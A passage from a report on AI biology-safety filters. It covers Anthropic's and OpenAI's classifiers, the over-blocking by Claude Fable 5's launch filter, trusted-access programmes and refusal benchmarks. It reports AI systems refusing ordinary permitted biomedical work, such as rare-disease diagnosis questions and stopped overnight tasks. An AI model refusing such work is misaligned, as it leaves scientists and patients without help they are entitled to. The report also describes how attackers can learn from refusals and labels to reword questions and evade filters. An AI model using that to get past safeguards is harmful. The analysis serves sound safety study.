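| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Security probably improved too, but the counts are too small to be sure. At the old rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts at the final design, and they found one. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. Expert testers outside the paid programme found some in the third design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

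The refusal rate fell less than the paper's comparison of 0.05% with 2025's 0.38% suggests, because the older figure came from different rules and a different version of the classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own copy of the old design, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a drawback for biologists. In the final system, the classifier can overrule the probe and usually does. During a month-long silent trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused only 0.05%. But the probe supplies more than half of the final score, so some of its bias against harmless scientific requests may remain.

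Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that such classifiers take about 5% of inference cost, the cost of running a model to answer its users. That is well below the first paper's 23.7%, but well above what the newest design might suggest, since 3.5% of 23.7% is less than 1%. The estimates may cover different models and sets of classifiers. Even at 5%, a company that spent $1 billion a year on answering users would spend $50 million of it on classifiers.

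### OpenAI's topic check and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages but divides the work differently. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is related to biology or chemistry. If it is, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, checks the answer against OpenAI's internal list of threat categories and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk one.

Recognising a topic is much easier than recognising danger, so OpenAI's first stage can be simple and quick. But it can't clear any biology question, so a pupil's homework on cells and a virologist's failed experiment both go to the reasoner. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm, so it can let the pupil's question through. OpenAI's design therefore probably sends a larger share of biology questions to the second check, which takes more computing, but it may miss fewer dangerous questions at the first stage.

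With GPT-5.6, which came out in 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does, and it kept them for GPT-6 Astra. When a classifier flags an answer, the answer pauses while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is harmless, the answer resumes, so a false alarm causes only a short wait. OpenAI uses the classifiers only for higher-risk cases and has to train new ones for each model, because the patterns of activations differ.

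OpenAI reports the two-stage system's recall, which is the share of the items it should flag that it does flag. For GPT-5.6, the company gives a recall of 94.8% for biology overall, 87.7% for users' prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers. The overall figure is presumably higher because the system has two chances to catch each exchange. If the two checks failed independently, they would together miss only about 1.3% of exchanges, but the system missed 5.2%, so the same difficult cases seem to get past both.

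OpenAI built the test from hard cases, including borderline conversations from real use and others its investigators picked out, so recall on plainer requests may well be higher. A determined attacker who keeps adapting could lower recall. In an early trial on tasks that stand in for designing new threats, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the testers' key prompts. In offline tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

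Recall alone doesn't show how well a filter works, because a filter that blocked every biology question would have a recall of 100%. OpenAI's recall figure of 94.8% is almost the same as the 95% in the invented example above, but the company gives no false-alarm rate with its GPT-5.6 figures. Without that rate, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether one flag in 10 is right or one in 10,000.

### What happens after a flag

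Most flags are probably wrong, so the response to a flag matters a great deal to ordinary users. It also matters to attackers, who can learn from it.

A refusal is the simplest response and the most annoying for someone with an innocent question. It also shows attackers that an attempt has failed, so they can reword the question and try again until they get an answer. OpenAI's experience with outside testers suggests that such feedback is valuable. The company gave them inside access, which included seeing in real time how its classifiers had labelled each attempt, and found that this let them look for weak points far more systematically than the ordinary product would. A refusal reveals much less than those labels, but any user can see it. Stopping an answer halfway helps attackers more than refusing at the start, because it also shows roughly which part of the answer triggered the filter.

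Less detailed answers, like those OpenAI has trained its models to give since GPT-5, give away less because an attacker may not be able to tell whether the model is withholding information or doesn't have it. But a scientist may not be able to tell either, and might mistake a deliberately vague answer for the best the model can do and give up on a tool that could have helped under a trusted access programme.

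In the invented example, the two checks wrongly flag 1,000 people. With a fallback, each of them would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Because false alarms then do less harm, a company can use a stricter classifier. Anthropic lets users see when Fable 5 hands over to Opus 5, which is fair to them, but an attacker can learn as much from this as from a refusal.

Account review reveals little to an attacker, because the user may not know about it until the company acts. OpenAI may send an account that sets off enough warnings to a more thorough automated review, and in some cases to a person. But a mistake is far more serious than wrongly blocking one answer, because a researcher can lose the whole account and a stranger may read their work during the review. When the account belongs to a business that has built a product on OpenAI's models, a ban could cut off all of its customers.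 OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each customer's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person.

An imperfect classifier is also more useful when reviewers can look at repeated flags. A serious attacker would probably need help with many steps, so OpenAI worries less about any single answer that slips through. If someone asked 20 dangerous questions, a filter that catches 95% of such questions would flag about 19. Nineteen flags are a much stronger warning than one, but a vaccine laboratory working on a dangerous virus could easily produce as many in an afternoon. The reviewer then needs to know who is asking, and may not be able to tell from the questions alone.

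## Correcting a filter that blocks too much: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that made little distinction between biology questions and blocked almost all of them. Anthropic chose this approach to avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months. It later wrote that it had expected many false positives and had known that biologists would find them frustrating.

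In principle, everyone still got an answer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude would route biology and cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 had replaced in this role by August. Users also saw a notice of the switch, so a biologist at least knew to try another tool. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with a separate restriction that made Fable give some users deliberately weakened answers without telling them, which critics disliked much more.

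Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "sometimes catch harmless requests" but said they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That average covers all of Fable's users, most of whom presumably ask about topics other than biology, so it could stay below 5% even if the filter made Fable useless for biology. For example, if 30 of every 1,000 sessions involved biology and the biology filter interrupted all 30, while the cybersecurity filter interrupted another 10, the overall rate would be only 4%.

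The original filter was in use for less than six weeks in all. Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and it restored access on 1 July, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The dispute was about cybersecurity, and so was the new classifier that Anthropic trained in response, so the model still blocked too many biology questions when it returned.

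### What users ran into

Within days of the launch, an outside tester using the name seconds0 measured how much the filter blocked. The tester took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked for only the letter of the right answer. Fable blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

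Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that Fable was really stricter about school biology than about virology. But a single letter is of no use to an attacker, so the classifier was presumably reacting to the subject rather than to any danger in the answer. Anthropic also restricted computer security, yet Fable answered all 15 exam questions in that field.

Some complaints came from working scientists. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about fallbacks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Executive Brief calls the switch in that tool silent, while Fortune describes a visible notice, so users may have had different experiences in different products. Customers and researchers also said the filter could fire on the first message of a session.

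The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Such a stop can disrupt a user's work much more than one blocked question. Someone who leaves Claude to clean up the data from a clinical trial overnight might find in the morning that it stopped at the third file.

In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux asked readers to imagine that every future model had to have Fable's launch safeguards. Cremieux argued that people then could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and that a history of interest in biology might get all their questions refused. The test by seconds0 supports the point about coursework. But Anthropic presented the launch filter as temporary, so the argument is stronger against making such a filter permanent or compulsory than against using one for a few weeks.

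The filter also made it harder to find out how good Fable was. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. That moved it from second place to 94th.

The same article gives results for Agents' Last Exam, where the fallback did work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others, so the gap of about five points is only a rough measure of what users lost.

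### The CDC case

The most serious complaint is the worst documented. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* says in a single sentence that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't name the model, give a date or say who reported the incident.

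The model was probably not Fable 5, because the CDC was already briefing reporters on its hantavirus response on 14 May (CDC, 2026), almost four weeks before Fable came out. Earlier Claude models also had filters that could stop this kind of work. In May, a user called pell wrote *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, which describes asking Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filters paused the chat and gave pell the option of continuing with Sonnet 4, an older model. The CDC researchers may have run into the same filter.

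It is also unclear how the researchers had access to Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, cut off its employees' access after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The researchers could have used Claude before the ban or gotten access another way.

If the account is right, over-blocking did more harm here than in any of the other complaints, because a disease agency in an outbreak has little time to look for another tool. The problem would also be hard to fix by improving the classifier. Work on a dangerous virus is dual-use research, which Anthropic means to block for ordinary users, so the filter might have been applying its rules correctly, and the researchers would have needed an exception to them.

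### The July study

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues ran a much larger test in July, reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). They gave eight sets of biomedical questions to Fable 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. They asked each model each question once, without worked examples or background instructions, through the API, the connection developers use to build their own products on a model. They marked the answers against fixed keys and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

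Fable refused 1,945 of the 6,845 questions, or 28%. On the text questions, none of the other models refused more than 0.4% of any set.

| Question set | What it tests | Questions | Fable 5's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Reading images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Understanding research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
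| MedXpertQA (text) | Specialist medical exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA (images) | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Reading medical scans | 429 | 0% |

Fable scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals counted as wrong answers, compared with 95.0% for Opus 4.8. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%. A hospital that looked only at the first score would think that Fable, Anthropic's newest model, knew less medicine than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Fable refused or got wrong 258 questions, but all three other models answered 215 of those correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain many of the refusals.

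Most of the MedQA refusals concerned basic science. The paper's percentages imply that Fable refused about 30% of the questions from Step 1, the part of the licensing exam on the science behind medicine, such as how a drug acts on a receptor. It refused only about 3% of the rest, such as questions on how to treat a patient. On the MedXpertQA image questions, it refused about 29% of those on basic science and 4% of the others. One would expect roughly this pattern from a filter meant to block biology but allow medicine.

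The refusals on RareBench don't fit this explanation. RareBench questions list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely diagnoses, which is ordinary clinical work, and Fable refused nearly all of them. Okonkwo and colleagues then asked the 1,115 refused questions again in plainer words, and Fable still refused 1,011.

Fable's refusals seemed to depend partly on the type of disease. It refused 99.7% of cases in one group, mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. In another group it refused only 48.8%, and the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper reports these rates as results for the original wording, but the case counts match the second run. Disease type doesn't explain every decision, because Fable answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited connective tissue disorder, and refused a third.

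Okonkwo and colleagues concluded that this behaviour did not match the safeguard Anthropic had documented. Anthropic had described a classifier for dual-use content that could help someone do harm, and its example came from pathogen design, which is very different from diagnosing a sick child. Anthropic had also said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged questions, but the API listed Fable 5 as the model in all 1,945 refusals, and every refused RareBench question got an empty reply. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the classifier was acting far beyond its stated scope or another, undocumented safeguard was involved.

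Anthropic said in August that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology, which makes the first explanation much more likely. But Fable still answered about 70% of the basic-science questions in MedQA, so the filter was less consistent than the announcement suggests. The fallback may have been missing because Anthropic built it into its own apps and left outside developers to set up their own, though the study did not test this. Whatever the cause, someone using a product built on the API could have got no answer where a user of Claude's own app got a slightly worse one.

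The paper also compares its refusal rates with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, but the comparison is weak because all the study's questions were biomedical and most real sessions are not. Exam questions also differ from what doctors and students type into a chatbot, and a single run can't show how often the filter would change its decision on the same question. But these limitations can't explain a 99.4% refusal rate on a set of questions that three other models answered.

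### The August rewrite

Anthropic announced the correction on 7 August. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier constitution and retraining the classifier. The new constitution, written with expert feedback, describes harmless uses in detail.

The revision narrowed the filter's safety margin, and Anthropic says the classifier also got better at noticing subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions. Narrowing the margin is riskier than improving the classifier, because the new filter could let through an attacker's request that looks very likely benign, which the old filter might have blocked. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from each change.

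### What an 85% reduction means

Anthropic says its tests showed about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. That figure includes requests the filter was right to block. Suppose fallbacks fell from 1,000 to 150, and both totals include the same 50 dual-use requests that Anthropic wanted to block. Mistaken blocks would then have fallen from 950 to 100, a drop of 89%.

The figure also indicates how inaccurate the launch filter was. If the new filter doesn't miss much that the old one caught, then at least about 85% of the original biology fallbacks were for questions that Anthropic now thinks Fable should answer. The true share is probably higher, since Anthropic says some false positives remain.

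The 85% cut applies only to biology fallbacks, and Fable also has filters for other subjects, so a customer's total fallbacks would fall by less. Suppose a chat app has 1,000 fallbacks a day, 600 of them for biology. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks removes 510, so the total falls by 51%. Suppose a programming tool also has 1,000 a day, but 900 are for cybersecurity and only 100 for biology. The same cut removes 85, so the total falls by 8.5%. The biology figure is a better measure of the change to the biology classifier, because the fall in the total also depends on what people use each product for.

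Neither measure shows how many dangerous requests the filter misses. Switching the filter off would have cut biology fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate for the old filter or the new one, so "generally" could mean 99% of dangerous requests or 85%.

Anthropic could have answered this question by running both classifiers on the same dangerous requests and publishing both results. It might not want to reveal the requests, but an attacker would learn very little from the percentages.

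Outsiders can at least check the other half of the claim by repeating the July study on the revised filter. This would show whether Fable now answers the RareBench questions, which look like the clinical work Anthropic meant to allow. A low refusal rate would be good evidence that the rewrite fixed more than the most obvious mistakes.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported another large drop in false positives, this time a 60% drop in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Blocking a request for that work, which was correct under the old rules, would count as a false positive under the new ones. A company can therefore reduce its false positives by changing what it allows as well as by building a better classifier.

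Anthropic announced that it had developed a programme with the US government to give scientists access to Mythos 5.1 for biology, and it expected to open the programme soon. For ordinary users, the main restriction on research seems to have stayed in place through the release of Fable 5.2 in November.

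## Making exceptions for vetted scientists

Anthropic's corrections to Fable's filter did little for a virologist who needs help with a vaccine experiment, because Anthropic intends to block that work. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help either, since the virologist's question can match an attacker's word for word, and a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same question about a failing virus culture, and one of them is planning an attack. The filter must either allow the question for everyone or block it for everyone. Asking people to state their purpose adds little, since the attacker can also claim to be making a vaccine. If the company instead asks for proof that they work at a recognised laboratory, and 800 of the 999 honest researchers can provide it, those 800 get an answer. The other 199 don't, and neither does the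 attacker, unless the attacker works at one too.

Trusted access shifts the decision from the question to the person asking. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose this for AI tools that design proteins, modelled on the rules requiring banks to verify their customers. They argue that nobody can yet predict reliably whether a new protein would be harmful, so the company running the tool should also consider whether it trusts the user. If a flu vaccine researcher generates something that resembles a viral protein, a reviewer can see that it fits the declared project and let the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely at the same result from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial DNA.

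A chatbot's written advice is easier to judge than a protein design, so the technical part of this argument applies less strongly to chatbots. But the problem of intent is the same. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, from Tom's Guide, reports that some scientists hid the purpose of their work to avoid setting off Claude's safeguards, and that a single biology request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project.

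### OpenAI's exceptions

OpenAI can give vetted users looser filters on its main models, or access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models it built for life-science research.

Only organisations can apply for looser filters on OpenAI's main models. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the person who fills in the form has to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research has to fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, public-health work and supervised teaching. According to *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page for institutions that have contracts with OpenAI, the models can then give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help linked to weapons or other acute risks.

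GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 version of the model, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for more advanced biology, and it includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind for a limited set of organisations. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access.

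Most applicants for GPT-Rosalind need a business contract with OpenAI, but a laboratory at a US university can apply through a separate academic plan. On the application form, *Request access*, OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit, good internal oversight and tight control over who can log in. The person applying also has to pass a government ID check.

OpenAI's terms for the main models let it suspend an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and set out no appeal. A false statement on the form is a serious breach of contract, and the organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. In both programmes, OpenAI can also take smaller steps, such as asking for more information or adding restrictions.

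### A model trained not to refuse

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. The company also trained it "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI runs it without the automated monitors that can block unsafe answers in real time on its public models, and calls trusted access the primary safeguard.

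If the model fails to recognise a malicious request, the user gets the answer, and OpenAI can find out only afterwards. It monitors for misuse using safety classifiers, warning signs from accounts and organisations, information from customers and, where available, specialist review. The system card gives no time limit for these checks.

The tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that refusal training is a weak barrier by itself. But Anthropic had invited the attackers in those tests to try to break a filter. GPT-Rosalind's users work for organisations that OpenAI has checked, and their employer could lose access if they misused the model.

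The added danger also depends on how much more GPT-Rosalind-5.5 can do than GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated both models High for biological and chemical risk and found that the new one fell short of Critical. On a test of life-science research tasks, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.5. Its lead was larger on troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures, where it scored 53.3% to GPT-5.5's 44.1%. That result is more worrying, because practical help with troubleshooting can get someone past a failed experiment. However, it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on a virology troubleshooting test, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology. The missing filters probably add more to the risk than the extra training does.

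These details apply to the 5.5 model as OpenAI released it in June. OpenAI has since described separate safeguards for the Discovery tier, and it may filter GPT-6 Rosalind differently.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and announced on 27 August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants. In September it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon, and by November life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not say in any of these announcements how many participants it had enrolled.

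A vetted drug researcher can use Mythos 5.2 for the protein design that Fable blocks. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters, which may be enough for a laboratory that doesn't need Anthropic's strongest model.

Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted organisations. Its product page gives fewer details than OpenAI's application forms. It does not list the vetting checks or the biology requests that Mythos still blocks, so a virologist could not tell from the page whether a project on a dangerous flu strain would qualify.

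| Programme | Who may apply | Models | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | OpenAI's main models | More detailed dual-use answers |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | GPT-Rosalind 5.5 | Help with everyday research, under stricter monitoring than in Research |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | GPT-Rosalind 5.5; GPT-6 Rosalind for some | Help with advanced biology |
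| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science organisations | Mythos 5.2; some Opus and Sonnet models | Looser biology filters than on the public models |

### Vetting people or institutions

An AI company can save a lot of work by vetting organisations instead of individual scientists. A university has already checked its researchers' qualifications, and it may have a biosafety committee that reviews their experiments. It would also have a reason to be careful about whom it vouches for under the proposal by Feldman and colleagues, because an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff.

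At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, the IT department provides GPT-Rosalind to researchers in a dedicated workspace and gives them guidance on responsible use. Scientists there can get access without negotiating with OpenAI themselves.

Scientists without that kind of support describe a different experience in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One left Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, running overnight before a deadline in August, but it stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. This person feared that the scheme would create another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where computing power and laboratory supplies are already hard to get.

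A virologist in Taiwan wrote that OpenAI's filter had blocked a question about whether a cell's acidity changes during a virus infection. The virologist paid for a personal account because the university had no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's automated help system kept repeating the advice to set up a workspace and apply for access.

A US doctoral student with five years of experience in immunology had already given OpenAI proof of identity but still could not apply for an exception as an individual. The student said the filter got in the way of half their work. Another researcher only wanted ChatGPT to proofread a finished manuscript.

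These accounts are anonymous, and people who had no trouble with the filter had little reason to post, so the thread can't show how common such problems are. But the complaints about individual applications match OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI did not reply in the thread. It acknowledges on its help page about special access that its safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", and defends them as a conservative approach to dual-use cases. The academic plan might now help the doctoral student, if the head of the laboratory applied, but the virologist in Taiwan can't use it. The university could apply for Trusted Access even without an OpenAI account, but it would need someone with the authority to sign for it. It would also have to name a person to watch for insider threats and agree to cover certain legal costs if its staff broke the terms. A university that won't pay for a subscription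 may not accept those obligations for one virologist.

In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Any principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution could apply and add the rest of their laboratory. But biologists still had to use Opus models, so the offer reduced the cost for poorly funded laboratories without loosening the filter.

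Feldman and colleagues think people who don't belong to an institution have little reason to use tools that could design a dangerous pathogen. They contrast such tools with general chatbots, which have legitimate uses for a much wider public. By that reasoning, an organisations-only rule makes sense for GPT-Rosalind Research but is much harder to justify for ordinary ChatGPT, where people without an exception may have a question about cell acidity blocked.

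A company could vet individuals for a middle level of access. The doctoral student suggested a yearly check of a person's background, field of work and publications. Anthropic already does something similar in computer security. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, independent researchers can apply as individuals, though only for the tier meant for defensive work. Biology may call for more caution, but the same compromise could let an independent immunologist get help with cell cultures but not with dangerous viruses.

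Feldman and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead sponsor an outsider, check the project and take responsibility for it. They would treat a refusal as a sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university might refuse an honest stranger only because it gains nothing by sponsoring them and could lose its own access.

### One country or many

Some of these programmes favour US organisations. OpenAI limits its academic plan to US universities and offers government access to selected US agencies and allied partners. When the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, Anthropic first restored the model to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

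A company has practical reasons to start in one country. It can check a local university's status more easily than that of a small institute abroad, and it may need government permission to export a model. A state with a weapons programme could also set up a research institute abroad as a front. Feldman and colleagues concede that vetting is not a complete defence against this. A state with enough money could presumably set up its front inside the United States instead, so a rule based on location would catch only some fronts.

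Such a rule also excludes scientists in places where outbreaks happen. OpenAI has made an exception for work on defences against disease. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, qualified applicants anywhere in the world can ask the company to sponsor their use of GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI has also given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development. The exception could help a foreign team building an early-warning system for epidemics, but probably not a lone virologist with a basic question about infected cells.

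### Monitoring, privacy and the approved insider

When an AI company loosens its filters, it relies more on monitoring how people use the model, which can put off scientists with secrets to protect. Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, including any questions a drug company asks about molecules it hasn't yet patented. Anthropic plans to let customers store the data on their own systems while its automated checks still run. Until then, some computer-security customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing, but its Mythos page mentions no such exception for life scientists.

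OpenAI's privacy protections depend on the contract. The company doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default, but it warns that the privacy arrangements for large customers don't automatically extend to the academic plan. A university laboratory may therefore have to accept weaker terms than a pharmaceutical company.

The hardest person to detect is an approved scientist who decides to misuse the model. Vetting can confirm that someone is a virologist, but it can't rule out that they will later do harm. Feldman and colleagues recommend comparing each user's activity with their declared project, which would probably expose a yeast specialist who suddenly asked about dangerous viruses. It works much less well for a virologist. If a vaccine laboratory's normal work sets off 100 warnings a week, an insider who added three more would hardly stand out, and a reviewer who opened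 those three would find questions that fitted the approved project.

OpenAI leaves part of this problem to its customers, who must restrict GPT-Rosalind to people who need it and take precautions against misuse by insiders. For the main models, OpenAI's terms list measures such as regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a way to report misconduct anonymously. A colleague in the same laboratory may well notice something a classifier would miss, such as an unplanned experiment. But some institutions will apply these measures carelessly, and OpenAI's published terms don't commit the company to inspecting them. Feldman and colleagues accept that no system of access control fully solves the problem.

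A company can limit the damage by giving each person only the access their project needs. The Discovery and Research tiers limit access in this way for whole organisations, and OpenAI also requires approved customers to limit it for their own staff. A statistician at a vaccine company, for example, may need help with trial data but not with growing viruses.

### Company or government as gatekeeper

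A government can check criminal and intelligence records that an AI company can't see. The US government already does this for scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens, through the Federal Select Agent Program. According to Feldman and colleagues, federal law determines which pathogens the rules cover and who may not handle them. The Justice Department carries out security assessments, and each registered laboratory then controls access day to day.

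They suggest a similar division for the riskiest AI models, with institutions doing the first check and a federal agency the second. They think this would be the hardest of their proposals to carry out because it would need dedicated money and staff. Anthropic's programme may be a step in that direction, but it's unclear from the company's announcements whether officials check individual applicants or only helped to design the scheme.

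Government control could also make access depend on politics. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Department of Health and Human Services cut off its employees' use of Claude, regardless of what individual scientists were working on.

If AI companies decide which scientists get exceptions, they may have to judge applications from competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had its own biology laboratory and was expanding its work on drugs. Anthropic might judge a rival drug company's application fairly, but the applicant might reasonably want someone else to review a rejection.

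A right of appeal would matter even more if companies shared their decisions. Feldman and colleagues propose a common list of banned users, so that a person caught by one company could not move to another. A scientist banned by one company by mistake could then lose access to every tool on the same day. The proposal leaves each company to decide how appeals would work.

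## Measuring what the filter blocks and lets through

A virologist deciding whether to apply for an exception needs to know what the ordinary filter blocks, but companies publish only some of this information. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate for GPT-5.6's classifiers, and Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for Fable 5's revised classifier. Anyone with access to a model can measure both rates by sending it questions and counting the refusals. Four research groups published large tests of this kind between May and August 2026.

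### Two error rates and one score

A test needs harmless questions that the filter should let through and dangerous ones that it should block. Ideally the two sets match. For example, if two requests are identical except that one names yeast and the other a dangerous virus, only the organism can explain a different reply. Researchers usually send each question several times, because a chatbot may refuse it once and answer it the next time. A judge, usually another language model, then labels each reply as an answer or a refusal.

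The labels give error rates for over-blocking and misses. The July study of Fable 5 measured only over-blocking because its questions were ordinary biomedical ones.

A single refusal rate combines correct refusals of dangerous questions with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Suppose researchers send 100 dangerous and 100 harmless questions to each of two hypothetical models. Model A refuses 90 of the dangerous questions and 60 of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 80 of the dangerous questions and 5 of the harmless ones. Model A refuses 75% of all the questions and model B 42.5%, so a ranking by refusal rate would put A well ahead on safety. But A refuses only 10 more dangerous questions than B, and it also refuses 55 more harmless ones.

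Youden's J, a measure from medical diagnostics, is the share of dangerous questions refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Model A scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and model B scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A perfect filter scores 1. A model that refuses every question scores 0, and so does one that refuses none, because neither distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones. A negative score means the model refuses harmless questions more often than dangerous ones.

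J gives the two errors equal weight, and few people in biosecurity would agree with that. A company that shares Heidecke's view of misses might still prefer model A. But dangerous questions are rare in real use. Among 10 million harmless questions and 10 dangerous ones, A would catch nine of the dangerous ones and B eight. To catch that one extra question, A would block 5.5 million more harmless ones than B. J is useful for comparing models, but a company choosing a filter needs to see both rates.

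### RefusalBench: one task, three targets

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) scored 19 models this way in May. They built 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. The prompts in each bundle set the same protein-design task and differ only in the target. The benign version uses a human protein with no biosecurity flags. The borderline version uses a protein from a pathogen that laboratories handle under high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use version uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism that needs maximum containment or appears on the US select agent list. Each model received each prompt five times, and a panel of other language models classified each reply by vote.

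Strict refusals, which exclude partial answers, ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% of replies. The table shows seven of the 19 models. Its last column gives results for 15 requests with an openly harmful aim instead of the dual-use prompts. The researchers wrote these requests as a check and have not published them.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | J with openly harmful requests |
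|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

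Grok 4.20 had the best J, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused nearly everything and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused almost nothing, yet both had a J close to zero.

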